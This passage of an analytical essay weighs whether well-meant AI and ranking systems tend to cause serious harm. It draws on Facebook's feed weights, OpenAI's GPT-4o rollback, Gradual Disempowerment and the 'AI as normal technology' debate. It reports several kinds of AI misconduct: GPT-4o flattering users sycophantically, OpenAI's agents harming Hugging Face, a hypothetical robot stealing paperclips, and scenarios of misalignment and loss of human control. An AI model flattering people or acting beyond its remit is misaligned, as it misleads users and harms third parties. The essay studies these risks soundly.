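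The GPT-4o update was a real case of software learning from approval in this way, though OpenAI noticed within days. Facebook's ranking fits Critch and Russell's "worse than expected" type in early 2018. By April 2020 it was closer to "willful indifference", in which makers allow a harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. Critch and Russell observe that staff who detect a risk may struggle to change a product that is already very profitable. Their taxonomy uses stories to show how good intentions could fail, so it can't establish how often this happens.

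*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if AI systems did exactly what their designers intend. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has much more reason to educate them and give them a say than one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. In the paper's account, competition pushes each firm to replace people with AI, and the firms then use their wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of replacing more.

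Kulveit and colleagues treat social media as a small precedent. They say that recommendation algorithms and A/B testing, which compares versions of a product on different users, have already made content more addictive, and that AI could find people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently. Societies would also have less time to develop what they call cultural "antibodies", such as the awareness of spam and online radicalisation that people acquired slowly and painfully.

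Facebook's history supports their point about dependence on people. The company changed its feed partly because users were contributing less and it needed their posts. If it could have filled the feed with AI-written posts, it would have had less reason to care about the decline. But losing human control over states and economies is far more extreme than an angrier feed, and their argument relies mostly on predictions about how fully AI will replace human work to connect the two. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

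### One failure and the rate of failure

The modest form of the argument is that good intentions do not guarantee good results. One clear case, such as Gemini's pictures, is enough to show this. Anyone who thinks more capable systems are an exception would have to explain why good intentions should be enough for them when they were not enough for simpler ones.

A list of failures can't establish the strong conclusion that more capable systems are likely to do serious harm, because a failure rate also depends on how many designs worked. Journalists investigate failures and courts hear about them, but few people study a spam filter that has worked for years.

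Suppose, with invented figures, that designers release 10,000 well-meant systems and 2 per cent of them, or 200, do serious harm. The press reports on 90 per cent of the harmful systems and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, so it covers 180 harmful systems and 98 harmless ones. Someone who knew only the systems in the news would think that 65 per cent of well-meant systems did serious harm.

Some failures also stay hidden. Outsiders learned how Facebook set its weights because an employee leaked the documents, and similar harms may have gone unnoticed at companies where nobody leaked anything. The publicly known cases could therefore make the failure rate look too high or too low.

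Better evidence would come from designs that researchers chose before anyone knew how they would turn out. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a small example, tested five rankings meant to improve people's feeds, and two of them significantly worsened users' experience. Both effects were small (less than 0.07 SD), and with only five rankings, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. This suggests that unwanted side effects are not rare even in careful work, but it provides almost no evidence about the rate of serious harm.

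The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence in the other direction. Suppose developers have released 300 comparable systems without one. If each release had carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance of this record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the record is evidence against risks above 1 per cent but not against lower ones. At a 1 per cent risk per release, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 100 releases would still be 63 per cent. The calculation also assumes that future systems will resemble past ones, which is false if the third premise is true.

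### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the strong conclusion. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but took decades to spread and remained under human control. In their view, organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything dangerous.

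Self-driving cars are the main evidence cited that markets can reward caution. Waymo, which has a reputation for careful deployment, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. With only a handful of companies, other explanations are possible, but it's reasonable to think that the careless firms lost business because of visible crashes.

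Narayanan and Kapoor themselves present social media as a case that went differently. Companies arguably neglected safety, market pressure didn't correct them and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happened mainly because harm from a feed is very hard to attribute, whereas people can usually trace a car crash to a fault in the car. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

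This is a large concession, because the two kinds of harm can occur in the same product. Users could spot GPT-4o's flattery in a single conversation, but it took a three-week trial to find that a sycophantic chatbot made people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives.

Caution in high-stakes work is also less dependable than the essay suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and by then the prediction was of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why complex models spread slowly in high-stakes fields, but hospitals were already using this one.

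Catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, has been called a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. An asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth was a speculative risk until they measured its path more precisely. The label therefore doesn't imply that the risk is small.

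AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. It also objects to giving speculative risks a lower priority. The last objection is sound, because uncertainty that research could resolve is a reason to do the research soon.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan answer Derek Thompson, a writer who accepts their view of AI and jobs but finds AI's dangers less normal. They grant that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They expect restrictions on powerful models to gain a few months at most, so they recommend resilience, such as helping hospitals and schools find and repair security holes. Their concession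 about attackers also applies to accidents, since OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face without Hugging Face having to adopt them.

### How quickly people can correct mistakes

Hirschman found it reassuring that people who run a policy for long enough can notice its faults and change it. Facebook and OpenAI both did this, but at very different speeds.

| | Facebook's MSI ranking | OpenAI's GPT-4o update |
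|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
| Staff find clear evidence of harm | April 2019, 15 months later | 27 April, 2 days later |
| Company makes the correction | September 2020, after another 17 months | 29 April, after another 2 days |

The dates for Facebook are approximate, since its staff had seen warning signs in 2018 and it had made partial corrections by the spring of 2020. Even so, OpenAI corrected its more capable system far more quickly. Users could see the fault, and OpenAI could return to an earlier version. At Facebook, the harm was in what publishers and parties chose to post, and correcting it threatened a measure the company used to judge itself. OpenAI's correction was also incomplete, because the version it restored was still somewhat sycophantic.

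Correcting problems quickly matters more when a system acts quickly. If harm builds up at a steady rate, a system that causes it 100 times as fast must be stopped in a hundredth of the time to limit the damage to the same amount. Facebook took about 32 months from launch to make the final change to the "angry" weight, and a hundredth of that is less than ten days.

Financial markets have already faced this problem. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares in minutes. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Critch and Russell point out that people could reverse the damage from the crash, but may not always be able to do so with more powerful AI.

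Other harms remain after the problem is fixed. People who turned off X's algorithm kept following the accounts it had shown them, and nobody can take back stolen data. Harm from a fast system can also go unnoticed for a long time. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July 2026 dated back to April, although the company may have known about them before it disclosed them.

Both sides of the debate recommend making actions easy to undo. Hendrycks and colleagues want researchers to design agents that prefer reversible actions and leave alone anything whose value is unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest similar safeguards from ordinary engineering, including automatic stops and giving each system access only to what it needs. People can adopt either approach without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

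AI could also improve foresight. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using machine learning to forecast the effects of decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, because much of the remaining uncertainty is chance. Even if they are right, software that only matched a trained forecaster could be valuable, because a company could consult it about every product change instead of a few.

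In *On the Limits of Design*, Mökander (2021) argues that it's hard to predict the result of even a benign attempt to nudge society, because people's reactions feed back into the system and no designer has all the relevant knowledge. He still thinks designers can identify better options and ways to reduce the risks. For instance, a company choosing between two rankings can judge which is likely to do less damage without predicting all the effects of either.
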